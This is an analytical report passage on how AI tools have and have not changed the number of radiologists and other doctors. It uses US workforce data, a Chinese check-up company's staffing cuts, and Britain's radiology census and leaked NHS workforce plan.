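The number of doctors needed also depends heavily on how lawmakers word any requirement to keep a doctor involved. If a clinic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor takes two minutes to check each one, the checks take 33 hours. If the law requires only that a responsible doctor check a sample of 5%, they take less than two hours. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz expects doctors to manage thousands more patients each in this way. Patients would still have a doctor to hold accountable, but one doctor could cover renewals that would take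 20 doctors to check in full.

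## What has happened to radiologists' jobs since 2016

AI companies have made more medical software for radiologists than for any other doctors. Of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had approved by early 2026, 1,041 were for radiology, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). If AI has changed the number of doctors hospitals employ, the change should be easiest to see in radiology. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the number of radiologists has kept growing, but one large Chinese company has cut its number of radiologists by more than half.

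### Hinton's prediction

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or by 2026 at the latest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

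Hinton has since told The New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most medical images within a few years, which would make radiologists much more efficient. Radiologists would then spend less time on each scan, but their number could still rise or fall.

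The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience in 2016 and found the argument compelling. *Prediction Machines*, which he then wrote with two colleagues, listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technology, and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked. The book left open whether radiologists or other staff would fill these roles.

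If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken no new radiology trainees from 2017, the country would now have 4,000 to 5,000 fewer radiologists, more than a tenth of the total. Training takes five or six years, so the first missing group would have been due to finish in 2022 or 2023. Hospitals train more than 1,000 radiologists a year.

### Numbers, pay and vacancies in the United States

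The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in the last ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. A study led by Ajay Malhotra at Yale found a 12% rise between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Both figures are equivalent to about 1% a year. The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

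The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional body, reports faster growth. Its research arm, the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, counted 17.3% more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014, or about 1.8% a year. The difference between the two growth rates is nearly as large as the slower rate, so a small effect of AI on the number of radiologists would be impossible to detect in these counts.

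News reports have also overstated the official forecast. CNN reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology employment from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Bureau's own table shows radiologists' jobs rising from 28,200 to 29,000, or 3%, the same as the average. The Bureau counts fewer radiologists than the other sources, probably because it puts 340,700 doctors in a category for "all other" physicians.

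Pay has risen faster than employment. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a survey by the medical news site Medscape, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Works in Progress put the average at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so real pay rose by roughly a tenth using the Works in Progress figure and a fifth using Medscape's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower average, $359,820 in May 2024, but its wage survey leaves out self-employed doctors, including many partners who share a practice's profits.

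Employers are also struggling to fill posts. The recruitment site RadBoard counted 7,469 radiology job advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. That is about one advertisement for every five radiologists, though the count may include the same job more than once. In a 2023 survey, 69% of radiologists said their organisation was understaffed, up from 67% a year earlier, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

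### Training places and departures

New American doctors enter specialties through a national match each March. The table uses figures from AuntMinnie (2026) and combines the two main kinds of diagnostic radiology training places, those that start straight after medical school and those that start a year later.

| Year | Places offered | Places filled | Unfilled | Share filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
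| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 | 100% |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 19 | 98.4% |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 25 | 98.0% |

Contrary to Hinton's advice, hospitals offered nearly 10% more radiology training places in 2026 than in 2022. The number of empty places has started to rise, mainly because fewer people apply. The APDR, which represents the directors of radiology training programmes, reports that the number of applicants has fallen by 15.5% since 2023. There were still about 2,030 applicants for some 1,270 places in 2026, counting places for doctors who have already done some training.

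Fear of AI may be one reason. In early 2020, researchers surveyed 463 students at 32 American medical schools and concluded that AI had a significantly negative effect on their choice of radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*. Even among those who ranked radiology in their top three choices, about half were worried about AI. But the pool of applicants was larger in 2023 than it is now, so fear of AI cannot have pushed it steadily down since 2016. Nor has that fear deprived the country of many radiologists yet, because only 25 places, or 2% of the total, are empty.

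The share of radiologists who leave the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. In a workforce of 38,000, that is an increase from about 420 departures a year to 950. The extra 530 departures offset more than a third of the 1,449 radiology training places (including interventional radiology) offered in 2025. The rate had already reached 2.0% by 2019, so the pandemic explains only part of the rise. If AI made the job less exhausting and brought the rate back to its 2014 level, the workforce would gain more radiologists each year than it has from any recent increase in training places. If AI made the job worse, as some radiologists complain, more would leave.

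### The Mayo Clinic

People who argue that AI will not replace radiologists often cite the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group based in Minnesota. Lohr reported in May 2025 that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's prediction, to more than 400. Mayo also uses AI heavily, with a 40-person AI team in radiology and more than 250 AI models across the clinic. Theodora Potretzke, a Mayo radiologist, used to measure the volume of kidneys largely by hand. Software now does this at once, saving her 15 to 30 minutes each time.

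Mayo shows that a hospital can adopt a lot of AI and still hire. But the increase is about 140 radiologists, and Mayo is a famous employer that can recruit from other hospitals. The number of radiologists in the country grew only about 10%, so most hospitals could not have grown as Mayo did. Saving time on kidney measurements also affects few of a department's scans.

### How much AI American radiologists use

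About 30% of American radiologists routinely used AI in their work in 2025, according to Issue Number One. The American College of Radiology found in 2024 that nearly half of practices used some form of AI. Its analyst Dominick Parris warned against expecting AI to solve the shortage of radiologists, and he took the shortage as a sign that AI was not yet having much effect.

A rough calculation supports Parris. If 30% of radiologists use AI and it saves each of them 10% of their time, the saving across all radiologists is 3%. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. That is about 3.5% a year, so one year's growth would absorb the whole saving. The American record so far therefore reflects light use of narrow tools, most of which leave a radiologist reading every scan. It is weak evidence about what would happen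 if AI cut radiologists' hours by a third, as Langlotz expects within five years.

### Projections to 2055

*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, one of two thirty-year projections from the Neiman Institute, starts with the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023, subtracts departures and adds new trainees. It projects that the number will rise 25.7% to 47,119 in 2055 if training places stop growing after 2024, or 40.3% to 52,591 if they keep growing.

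*Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Drake and colleagues, forecasts demand. It uses insurance claims from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how many scans people of each age, sex and type of insurance have, then applies these rates to the Census Bureau's population forecasts. If the rates stay the same, imaging will grow by 16.9% to 26.9% by 2055, depending on the type of scan, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*. Christensen expects the present shortage to last because supply and demand are projected to grow at similar rates.

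The American College of Radiology has since published a less favourable estimate, in which supply grows by 20.9% if radiologists keep leaving at the rate they have since the pandemic. It also cites a federal projection that the country will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. If that projection is right, a 10% cut in radiologist hours per scan would end the shortage.

Radiologists doubted the two studies, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. There are good reasons to think the projections could be too high or too low. The higher demand projection implies growth of less than 0.8% a year, but caseloads have recently grown about four times as fast. At that pace, imaging would reach the level projected for 2055 in about seven years.

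The researchers also count scans, not the time radiologists spend on them. If AI cut hours per scan by 33% and imaging grew by 16.9% to 26.9%, the country would need 15% to 22% fewer radiologists in 2055 than in 2023, while supply would have grown by at least a fifth, leaving a large surplus. Small changes in the assumed growth rate or time saved per scan turn a shortage into a surplus, so the projections are a poor basis for deciding how many radiologists to train.

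### iKang's cut from 400 radiologists to 160

iKang Healthcare runs more than 150 check-up centres in 54 Chinese cities and interprets 7 to 8 million medical images a year, mostly X-rays and CT scans. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, a case study from the University of Hong Kong, describe how the company went from about 400 radiologists to 160 while the number of images stayed the same. The figures are the company's own, and nobody outside it has checked them.

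Before the change, two or three radiologists at each branch divided its images. A chief general physician then looked at the images alongside the patient's other results and wrote the final report. Under the new system, a branch uploads each scan, and AI software marks suspicious areas. A radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centres, then reads the whole scan. The company tried the software in a few places from 2021 and introduced it everywhere in 2025.

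iKang estimates that reading time fell by about half. That would reduce 400 radiologists to 200 if they had spent all their working time reading, so AI alone cannot explain the fall to 160. If they had spent only half their time reading, AI would have cut the number needed to 300, and other changes would have to account for the remaining 140 posts.

The regional centres are the most likely of those changes to have reduced the number of radiologists needed. Suppose ten branches each have enough images to occupy 1.2 radiologists. Each branch has to employ two, making 20 in all, but a single centre could read all the images with 12, a 40% cut without any AI. iKang's radiologists probably did have spare time. Eight million images a year shared among 400 radiologists is about 80 each per working day, and the remaining 160 now handle about 200 each. The company also kept the doctors with the best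 records, raised their basic pay and gave them bonuses for extra readings.

Gong and colleagues argue that the reading centres became possible because AI had freed capacity, but the order of events is less clear. iKang already had a dozen reading centres in June 2023, as its chief executive said in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI and big data boost health checkups, disease detection* (2023). That was two years before iKang finished introducing AI, though AI was already doing the first reading at the centres. Radiologists elsewhere read scans remotely long before they had AI. Since iKang changed its software, location, pay and staff over the same few years, nobody can tell from its totals how many posts each change removed.

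iKang says the new system misses fewer findings and that customer complaints, already few, fell by about half. The company pays for a customer's first specialist appointment when it flags a possible problem, so it has a financial reason to avoid false alarms. Complaints are a poor way to count missed cancers, which may take years to come to light.

The case study does not follow the 240 radiologists who left. Many may have found work in Chinese hospitals, which are short of radiologists. In that case the number of radiologists in China would not have fallen, even though the largest employers of radiologists for check-ups needed far fewer.

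### Why iKang cut radiologists and American hospitals did not

In European breast screening, AI saves time by replacing one of the two readings of each scan. iKang had no second reading to remove, since its two branch radiologists read different images. American scans also mostly get one reading, so the number of readings per scan does not explain why the number of radiologists grew in the United States but fell at iKang.

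The growth in scans explains much more. iKang sells annual check-ups, more than 60% of them through employers. The number of scans depends on how many staff those employers have and which tests they buy, and people don't have more chest X-rays because the reports are faster. To keep 400 radiologists busy after the change, the company would have needed two and a half times as many images. American hospital doctors order scans patient by patient, can order more when results arrive quickly, and have been ordering more every year.

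Radiologists at check-up centres also do different work from those in American hospitals. The centres produce large numbers of similar scans, most of them of healthy people, and a general physician deals with the customer afterwards. An American hospital radiologist may spend the day advising a surgeon, choosing scan settings and doing biopsies. Herpfer expects radiologists who save time on reading scans to spend more time on these other tasks, but at iKang there were few other tasks to move to.

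Rules requiring a doctor's signature distinguish the two cases less than one might expect. A radiologist still reads every iKang scan in full, so Medicare's refusal to pay for readings without a physician would not by itself stop an American company from copying the arrangement. Such rules protect radiologists from software that works alone, but not from employers who use software and reading centres to get two and a half times as many readings from each doctor.

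Rules on where the radiologist must work would offer more protection. Some iKang branches kept a radiologist on site because local regulations required it. If all 150 branches had needed one, the company would have had to keep at least 150 radiologists, not counting any at its centres. American states have a looser rule, under which a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. A radiologist can hold several licences, so this rule adds paperwork without setting the number of posts.

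Ownership probably matters too. One company ran all of iKang's branches and could decide to close 240 posts. Many American radiologists are partners in their practices. If they read faster, they can take on more scans or go home earlier, and they are unlikely to cut their own jobs. Ownership is changing, though. The number of practices with radiologists fell by 14.7% between 2014 and 2023, and the number of radiology-only practices fell by 31%, according to the American College of Radiology. Larger employers are better placed to pool their reading as iKang did, and while they have vacancies, they can save money by leaving them unfilled.

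### What the American record can prove

Employment is a poor measure of demand for radiologists. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point in reply to Lohr's article. Because training places limit supply, a fall in demand would lower pay rather than eliminate jobs.

Radiologists' pay has gone up, which is better evidence than the head count that demand has grown faster than supply. This doesn't show that AI has had no effect, because pay might have risen faster without it. Higher pay also doesn't mean that radiologists earn more per scan, since some of the increase is pay for more work. Jeff Chang, a former emergency-room radiologist who co-founded the radiology software company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of studies per radiologist keeps going up while the payment for them goes down.

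The post argues more broadly that radiologists have unusual protection from competition, so their experience reveals little about other occupations. It covers ten AI radiology products that a language model was asked to pick at random, each then checked by hand. Patients could not lawfully use any of them without a professional. Only one had a billing code, which providers could use only when a person also did some of the work. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would also risk losing a lawsuit before an unsympathetic jury.

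Ten products is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, finding none that patients could use is compatible with up to about a quarter of all products being open to patients. Language models also tend to pick well-known names when asked to choose at random. For employment, it matters more whether hospitals can use a product without a radiologist, since hospitals buy most of them. The evidence suggests that they mostly can't, because almost every American radiology product assists a doctor.

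The argument is convincing for translators or copywriters, whose customers can switch to software immediately. It is less convincing for other doctors, who have the same licences, similar billing rules and the same malpractice insurers as radiologists. Radiology is a reasonable guide to what happens to other doctors while those rules last, but not to what would happen without them.

### Why Americans have more scans

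Some commentators credit AI with the growth in radiologists' work. Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, told CNN that AI is "increasing demand for their services." The timing does little to support this. The number of radiologists grew by about 1% a year from 2010 to 2022, and few of them used AI for most of that period. Growth over the last ten years was also about 1% a year.

Causes other than AI explain the growth in scans. Older people have medical imaging at least twice as often as everyone else, according to Issue Number One, and the baby boomers are now passing 65. More Americans also gained health insurance after 2010. Christensen told the same outlet that imaging is "a diagnostic shortcut" for emergency doctors, who may find it easier to order a scan than to do a full examination. Fear of lawsuits also encourages them to order scans.

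Ageing and population growth are unlikely to explain most of the recent rise in caseloads. In the Neiman projections, population growth accounts for 73% to 88% of the future increase in imaging and ageing for the rest, according to Applied Radiology's *Academic Radiologists Look for Help from AI to Meet Demands*. Together they add less than 1% a year. Caseloads have grown by about 3.5% a year, so most of the increase probably comes from doctors ordering more scans for similar patients and from departures that left fewer radiologists to read them. Insurers could curb the growth in scan orders, as they did after 2008.

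AI could still be increasing the number of scans by making scanners faster. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that AI can produce a good MRI image from fewer measurements, which lets a hospital scan more patients in the same time. If a scan slot shrinks from 30 minutes to 24, a scanner that runs for ten hours a day can take 25 patients instead of 20. Radiologists then have 25% more scans to read, and AI would have to cut their reading time per scan by 20% to keep their hours level. A hospital that bought AI only for its scanners would need more radiologists. It is unknown how much of the recent growth in scans came from faster scanning.

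### No estimate of AI's effect on hiring or pay

No published study appears to have estimated AI's causal effect on radiologists' hiring or pay. The best research examines how radiologists use AI when reading scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked how radiologists used software for lung clots. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which professional radiologists performed no better on average when they saw AI predictions. That result gives employers little reason to hire fewer radiologists, but neither study measured hiring.

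A researcher could compare hospitals that adopted the same software in different years and follow their vacancies, pay offers and scans per radiologist, but the results would be hard to interpret. Hospitals that cannot find radiologists have the strongest reason to buy AI, so the buyers might have more vacancies than other hospitals even if the software was reducing vacancies. And while the country has more posts than radiologists, a radiologist whom one hospital no longer needs will probably take a job at another, so the first hospital's cut would not change the national total.

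## Doctor shortages in Britain and plans that count on AI

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and charges patients nothing for a scan or an operation, so staff time, rather than price, limits how much care people use, and patients wait when staff have no time to treat them. About 65% of waits for planned treatment in England are under 18 weeks, against a target of 92% (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*). Kirby also reports a think tank forecast suggesting that by 2029, on present trends, 92% of patients will start treatment within 35 weeks.

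When staff time rations care, the number of doctors is the starting point and the number of patients treated follows from it:

V = N × H ÷ h

Suppose patients need 100,000 scans a year and the current radiologists have time to read 68,000. The table shows what happens as AI cuts the time doctors spend on each scan.

| Cut in hours per scan | Scans the present radiologists can read | Radiologists needed to read 100,000, compared with those in post |
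| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68,000 | 47% more |
| 20% | 85,000 | 18% more |
| 32% | 100,000 | The same |
| 40% | 113,000 | 12% fewer |
| 50% | 136,000 | 26% fewer |

Britain has an estimated 32% shortfall of radiologists. Until AI cuts the time their work takes by that much, the time saved can go to patients who are already waiting, and the number of radiologists need not fall. The larger the shortfall, the more time AI can save before jobs are at risk. For American doctors as a whole, the estimated shortfall is only 4.2%.

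### The radiologists' census

The Royal College of Radiologists published its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* in June 2026. The College is the professional body for British radiologists and for clinical oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs and radiation. Each year it surveys the head of every NHS radiology department, and this time all of them replied. The NHS had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists, who are fully trained specialists, and 466 temporary ones. The College estimates that the NHS needs 7,175, which leaves it 2,313 short, or 32%.

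Demand for scans is growing faster than the number of consultants. Complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, rose by 9% in England in the latest year, while permanent consultants across Britain rose by 4.3%. At those rates, doctor-hours per case would have to fall by 4.3% a year to hold the shortfall at 32% (1.043 ÷ 1.09 = 0.957). The five-year averages are lower, at 5.9% for scans and 3.9% for consultants, and would require a fall of 1.9% a year. If those averages continued and AI saved no doctor time, the shortfall would reach 38% in 2030, close to the College's forecast of 40%.

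Langlotz estimates a 33% cut in American radiologists' hours over five years. The same cut in Britain would shrink its shortfall of radiologists to about 8% by 2030. But British consultants spend only 48% of their time reporting scans, less than he assumed. His figures imply a 40% cut in reading time, which would save them 19% of their week and still leave a 24% shortfall in 2030.

Reading time per scan would have to fall by two-thirds to close today's shortfall through faster reading alone. In the British breast-screening research, replacing the second reader with software cut reading time by only about a third, and few other scans have a second reader to replace. AI could also help with other work, such as the meetings where specialists discuss patients' cases. Consultants now spend 6.4 hours a week on these meetings, including preparation, up from about four hours in 2015.

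### Other ways to measure the shortage

The size of the shortfall depends on the standard used, and the College, which estimates it, represents radiologists. Britain has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, including trainees, while the European Union averages 12.7. Britain would need 23% more radiologists to match that average, which means it is 19% short of the number required.

Britain also has fewer doctors of all kinds per person than Germany, with 3.4 per 1,000 people compared with 4.6, according to *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026) by the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union. Britain would need 35% more doctors to match Germany, but this doesn't show that Germany has the right number. Sweden has 27 radiologists per 100,000 people, more than twice as many as Britain, and still ran the MASAI trial of software that saves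 radiologists' time.

Some of the scans in the College's estimate may also be unnecessary. The number of CT scans ordered in English emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while attendances per head stayed about the same. The College itself complains that doctors request too many scans that do not help the patient. If one scan in ten were unnecessary and radiologists' other work shrank in proportion, the shortfall would be about 25%.

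### What radiology departments say about AI

Three-quarters of British radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, but only about one in five said it had reduced their workload. The answers vary by task. The last three columns of the table cover only the departments that use AI for that task.

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Workload fell | No change | Workload rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
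| Marking findings on images | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Capturing images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Putting urgent scans first | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| Staff rotas | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | None |

The most common use of AI, marking findings, raised the workload about as often as it cut it. One radiologist told the College that software for strokes slowed reporting, because the doctor had to check its findings, often disagreed with them and then had to explain why in the report. Nearly a third of departments that use AI to capture images said their workload had risen, probably because faster scanning gives radiologists more scans to read. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI, but no head of department there reported any effect on workload.

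The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* argues that hospitals should use AI much more for administrative work, including drafting reports. This is plausible, since Langlotz also expects drafting to save more time than marking findings, but there is very little British evidence for it. Judging by its English figures, the census covers roughly 160 departments, so about 18 of them use AI to draft reports, and perhaps four said it reduced their workload. These answers were the impressions of heads of department, and nobody timed the work.

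Simpler changes seem to have helped more than AI. Among departments that tried to raise productivity in 2025 by adding administrative staff or sharing work among different kinds of staff, 70% said it worked, compared with 28% of those that introduced AI. The College began collecting data in September 2025, and some departments had only just installed their tools, so the answers may understate what AI can do now.

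AI has done better in cancer treatment. In Britain, 81% of cancer centres use AI, and they all use it to plan radiotherapy. The software outlines tumours and organs on a scan, and an oncologist checks the outlines. Three-quarters of these centres say it reduces their workload. Checking an outline is much quicker than drawing one by hand, whereas a radiologist has to look over the whole scan whatever the software marks. Britain is still 230 clinical oncologists short, according to Stephen Harden, the College's president, who says that AI "does not mean we need fewer doctors." That is true as long as AI saves less time than the missing doctors would work.

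### Hiring freezes and outsourcing

Even when patients need another radiologist, a hospital can employ one only if it has the money. In 2025, 38% of radiology departments reported a hiring freeze, up from 19% a year earlier. At the time of the survey, 18% of departments could not create new posts and 12% could not replace people who left. The other freezes had ended.

A hospital can therefore be short of radiologists while trained radiologists struggle to find jobs. One told the College that they qualified in March 2025 but didn't find a post until December, because hospitals kept withdrawing the funding. The BMA says that many fully qualified general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) are also unemployed or underemployed. In the terms used earlier, the need for doctors is far above the demand for them.

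Hospitals that cannot hire enough radiologists still have to get scans read. Their own staff read 62% of CT scans within contracted hours and 10% on paid overtime, and outside companies read the other 28%. In 2025 British hospitals spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary radiologists, twice as much as in 2021. Radiologists are therefore already covering much of the shortfall, at extra cost.

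The College calculates that £362 million would pay the salaries of 3,033 full-time consultants, more than the whole shortfall. That is about £119,000 each, which probably leaves out pension contributions and other employment costs. Hospitals would also struggle to find 3,033 more radiologists. About three in ten NHS consultants already read scans part-time for outside companies, and another 654 work mainly for them. Spending the money on salaries instead would partly move the same people's hours from one employer to another.

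Outsourcing companies and radiologists working overtime could be the first to lose work to AI. If software cut the time to report a CT scan by a third and radiologists spent the saved time on more CT scans, they could report 93% of today's scans within contracted hours. The cheapest response would be to cancel outsourcing contracts and overtime. Radiologists' total paid hours would fall, but the number on the NHS payroll would stay the same. The outside companies could also need fewer radiologists for each scan, since they already pool work from many hospitals, as iKang's reading centres do.

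A hospital under more financial pressure could go further and leave posts empty when consultants retire. The College expects the equivalent of 972 full-time consultants to retire by 2030. If hospitals replaced none of them, more than a fifth of permanent posts would disappear without any redundancies, even if patients were still waiting.

Money also limits training. English hospitals have to pay half the yearly cost of each trainee, and some turn places down. British radiology had about 11 applicants for each first-year training place in 2025, compared with four in 2013, while applications in the United States have fallen. Part of the British rise reflects greater competition for specialty training in general, so it is weak evidence that British doctors aren't afraid of AI.

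The College wants 10% more training places, and its economic modelling suggests this would close half the shortfall after ten years. The model assumes that productivity grows by 1.9% a year, so the College's case for more doctors also depends on each doctor doing about a fifth more work by the end of those ten years.

### From the 2023 plan to the leaked draft

England's plans for NHS staff have changed direction since 2023, when NHS England published the health service's first comprehensive staffing plan, the *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan*. It warned of a shortfall of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by 2036/37 if nothing changed, and proposed to double medical school places by 2031/32. It would have increased the number of hospital consultants by 49% between 2021/22 and 2036/37 but fully qualified GPs by only 4%, according to the UK government's *Government to tackle NHS workforce crisis with refreshed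 plan*.

Critics doubted that England could train so many people. The Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026) calculates that one in six first-year university students would have had to choose a clinical course by 2031/32. Lucina Rolewicz's *Plan B* (2025), a study for the Nuffield Trust, also calls the growth targets overambitious.

Labour, which won power in 2024, rejected the 2023 plan's aim of raising NHS headcount by 60% by 2037, according to Pulse's *Refreshed NHS workforce plan to include ‘fewer staff than projected’*. Under its 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025, the NHS would have fewer staff by 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, told Parliament that if staffing kept growing at the old rate, the whole country would work for the NHS by the end of the century, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Streeting pledges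 autumn workforce plan as MPs discuss ten-year health plan*.

The UK government promised a new workforce plan, and said in a call for evidence that patients would have a "doctor in their pocket" giving advice at any hour. In May 2026, the *Financial Times* obtained a draft of the plan. According to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, the draft called the existing recruitment targets "a path to financial ruin" and said that AI could "completely substitute" for some roles. It also suggested that AI could prepare consultations by picking out the key facts about a patient and the level of risk.

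The draft proposed that NHS staff numbers grow by 1.1% to 2% a year, instead of the 2.6% to 2.9% in the 2023 plan. Much of the reduction in planned growth would be in nursing. The 2023 plan would have added 170,000 to 190,000 nurses and the draft would add 50,000, according to *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026) by the Royal College of Nursing (RCN), the nurses' union and professional body.

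The draft would increase the number of GPs because it moves care out of hospitals. News reports, including Dean (2026), *NHS to recruit fewer staff but more GPs, leaked plan suggests*, said that England might need up to 49,000 more GPs by 2035. The doctors' magazine Pulse also gave the increase as 23%. These figures can't both be right, because if 49,000 were a 23% increase, England would already have 213,000 GPs, nearly as many as all the doctors in Britain. The 49,000 is probably the total, which would make the increase about 9,000.

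The plan calls for 9,000 more GPs, although it counts on AI and AI-only consultations would reduce the need for GPs more than for surgeons or obstetricians. The number of patients per full-time GP rose by 15% between 2015 and 2024, and the planners want GPs to take over work that hospitals do now. GPs also leave quickly. The Health Foundation found that over the same period, NHS general practice lost one full-time GP for every five extra doctors licensed as GPs.

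### How much productivity the draft requires

NHS staff would grow by 29% to 33% over ten years at the rates in the 2023 plan, and by 12% to 22% at those in the leaked draft. For the smaller workforce to provide as much care as the 2023 plan allowed for, output per worker would have to grow 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year faster than that plan assumed. The government expects AI to help with this, along with treatment outside hospital, prevention and a different mix of staff.

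The government's target is for NHS productivity to grow by 2% a year for three years. Productivity grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19, then fell sharply in the pandemic. The NHS may still be able to recover some of that loss, which would make 2% easier to reach at first. Experts consulted by the Health Foundation and the Strategy Unit in 2025 expected growth of 0.7% a year over five years and 1.0% a year over ten.

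AI scribes, which saved American clinicians about 3% of their day, would contribute little of the growth the draft requires. Even if every NHS worker saved as much time and spent it all on patients, the gain would average 0.3% a year over ten years, half the smallest extra gain the draft requires. Software that conducted consultations on its own could save far more, but the draft would then depend on changes in law and medical practice that England has not made.

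Staff might also spend the saved time on something other than patient care. The Health Foundation asked NHS clinicians what they would do with a freed hour. Only 27% chose patient care, while 17% would cut their overtime and 13% would work on improving the service. With three freed hours, improving the service was the most popular choice. The question was hypothetical, but the answers fit the American study of scribes, in which clinicians appear to have used about a third of the saved time for extra visits.

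The shortage would then last much longer. In the example at the start of this section, a 32% cut in hours per scan let radiologists read all 100,000 scans because they spent every saved hour on reading. If they spent only a quarter of the saved time on reading, they would read 76,000. Radiologists who finished on time or trained more junior doctors might stay in the NHS longer, which would also ease the shortage.

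General practice offers a precedent, as a national scheme there has since 2019 more than quadrupled the number of pharmacists, physiotherapists and other staff who treat patients in GP surgeries. Appointments per patient rose much less, and the Health Foundation found no sign in the appointment data that GPs had used the time the new staff freed to see more patients. GPs may have spent some of that time supervising the new staff.

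### The objections

The BMA's workforce lead, Amit Kochhar, called the draft a "massive, dangerous gamble." He said AI can help doctors but not replace them. He added that the plan would probably fail even if the software worked, because the NHS is bad at adopting technology and some of its institutions still struggle with decades-old systems. The BMA wants more posts and better pay for its members, so its opposition was predictable. But evidence from radiology supports Kochhar's point about adoption, since most departments using AI have seen no fall in workload.

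Growth in demand weakens the draft's main argument against hiring, which is that doctor numbers rose by 50% in a decade without improving access or outcomes. In radiology, the number of consultants grew by 3.9% a year and complex scans by 5.9%, so patients could wait longer even though the NHS had hired many more radiologists. Without the extra doctors, waits would presumably have been longer still.

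In June 2026 six organisations, including the RCN, the BMA and the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, asked the government to pause the plan. They wrote that the plan's assumptions about AI "risk overstating near-term productivity gains without sufficient evidence or safeguards." The number of people in England aged 75 or over will rise by 19% in the next ten years, and the signatories doubt that moving care out of hospitals will reduce demand as much as the planners expect.

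The King's Fund, a health think tank, considers having fewer staff than planned a valid political choice, provided that the government bases that choice on realistic assumptions about productivity and explains why it is confident.

NHS staff numbers in England are already growing more slowly than on even the draft's slower path. They rose by only 1,200 in the year to March 2026, the smallest rise in 13 years, according to the RCN's analysis. In a workforce of more than a million, that is about 0.1%, compared with at least 1.1% in the draft. AI is unlikely to be the cause, because few departments report that it saves them work. Tight budgets are a better explanation.

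### Waiting for the plan

The government had still not published the plan at the beginning of December 2026. It had first promised it for summer 2025, then for autumn, then for spring 2026. Streeting resigned as health secretary just before the leak, and the prime minister stepped down soon afterwards. Streeting's successor, James Murray, told MPs that summer that the work was "largely done," according to Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*. By October, Yvette Cooper was health secretary. According to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026), published on 3 December, the plan will be published in the new year.

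The government has not said how much work it expects AI to do. A minister, Karin Smyth, promised in August 2025 that the plan would set out its key assumptions, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). The 2% productivity target covers gains from every source, and the reported parts of the draft give no separate figure for AI. Until the government publishes one, nobody outside government can check whether the staffing numbers depend on AI scribes, which already exist and save a little time, or on software that treats patients on its own.

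Ministers want the time AI saves to go to patients and also to save money, and these aims conflict. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 budget the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin." He presented it as part of a digital overhaul meant to reduce government spending. If staff spend the saved time on patients, waiting times fall but the NHS saves little money. To save money for the Treasury, hospitals would have to cut outsourcing, overtime or posts.

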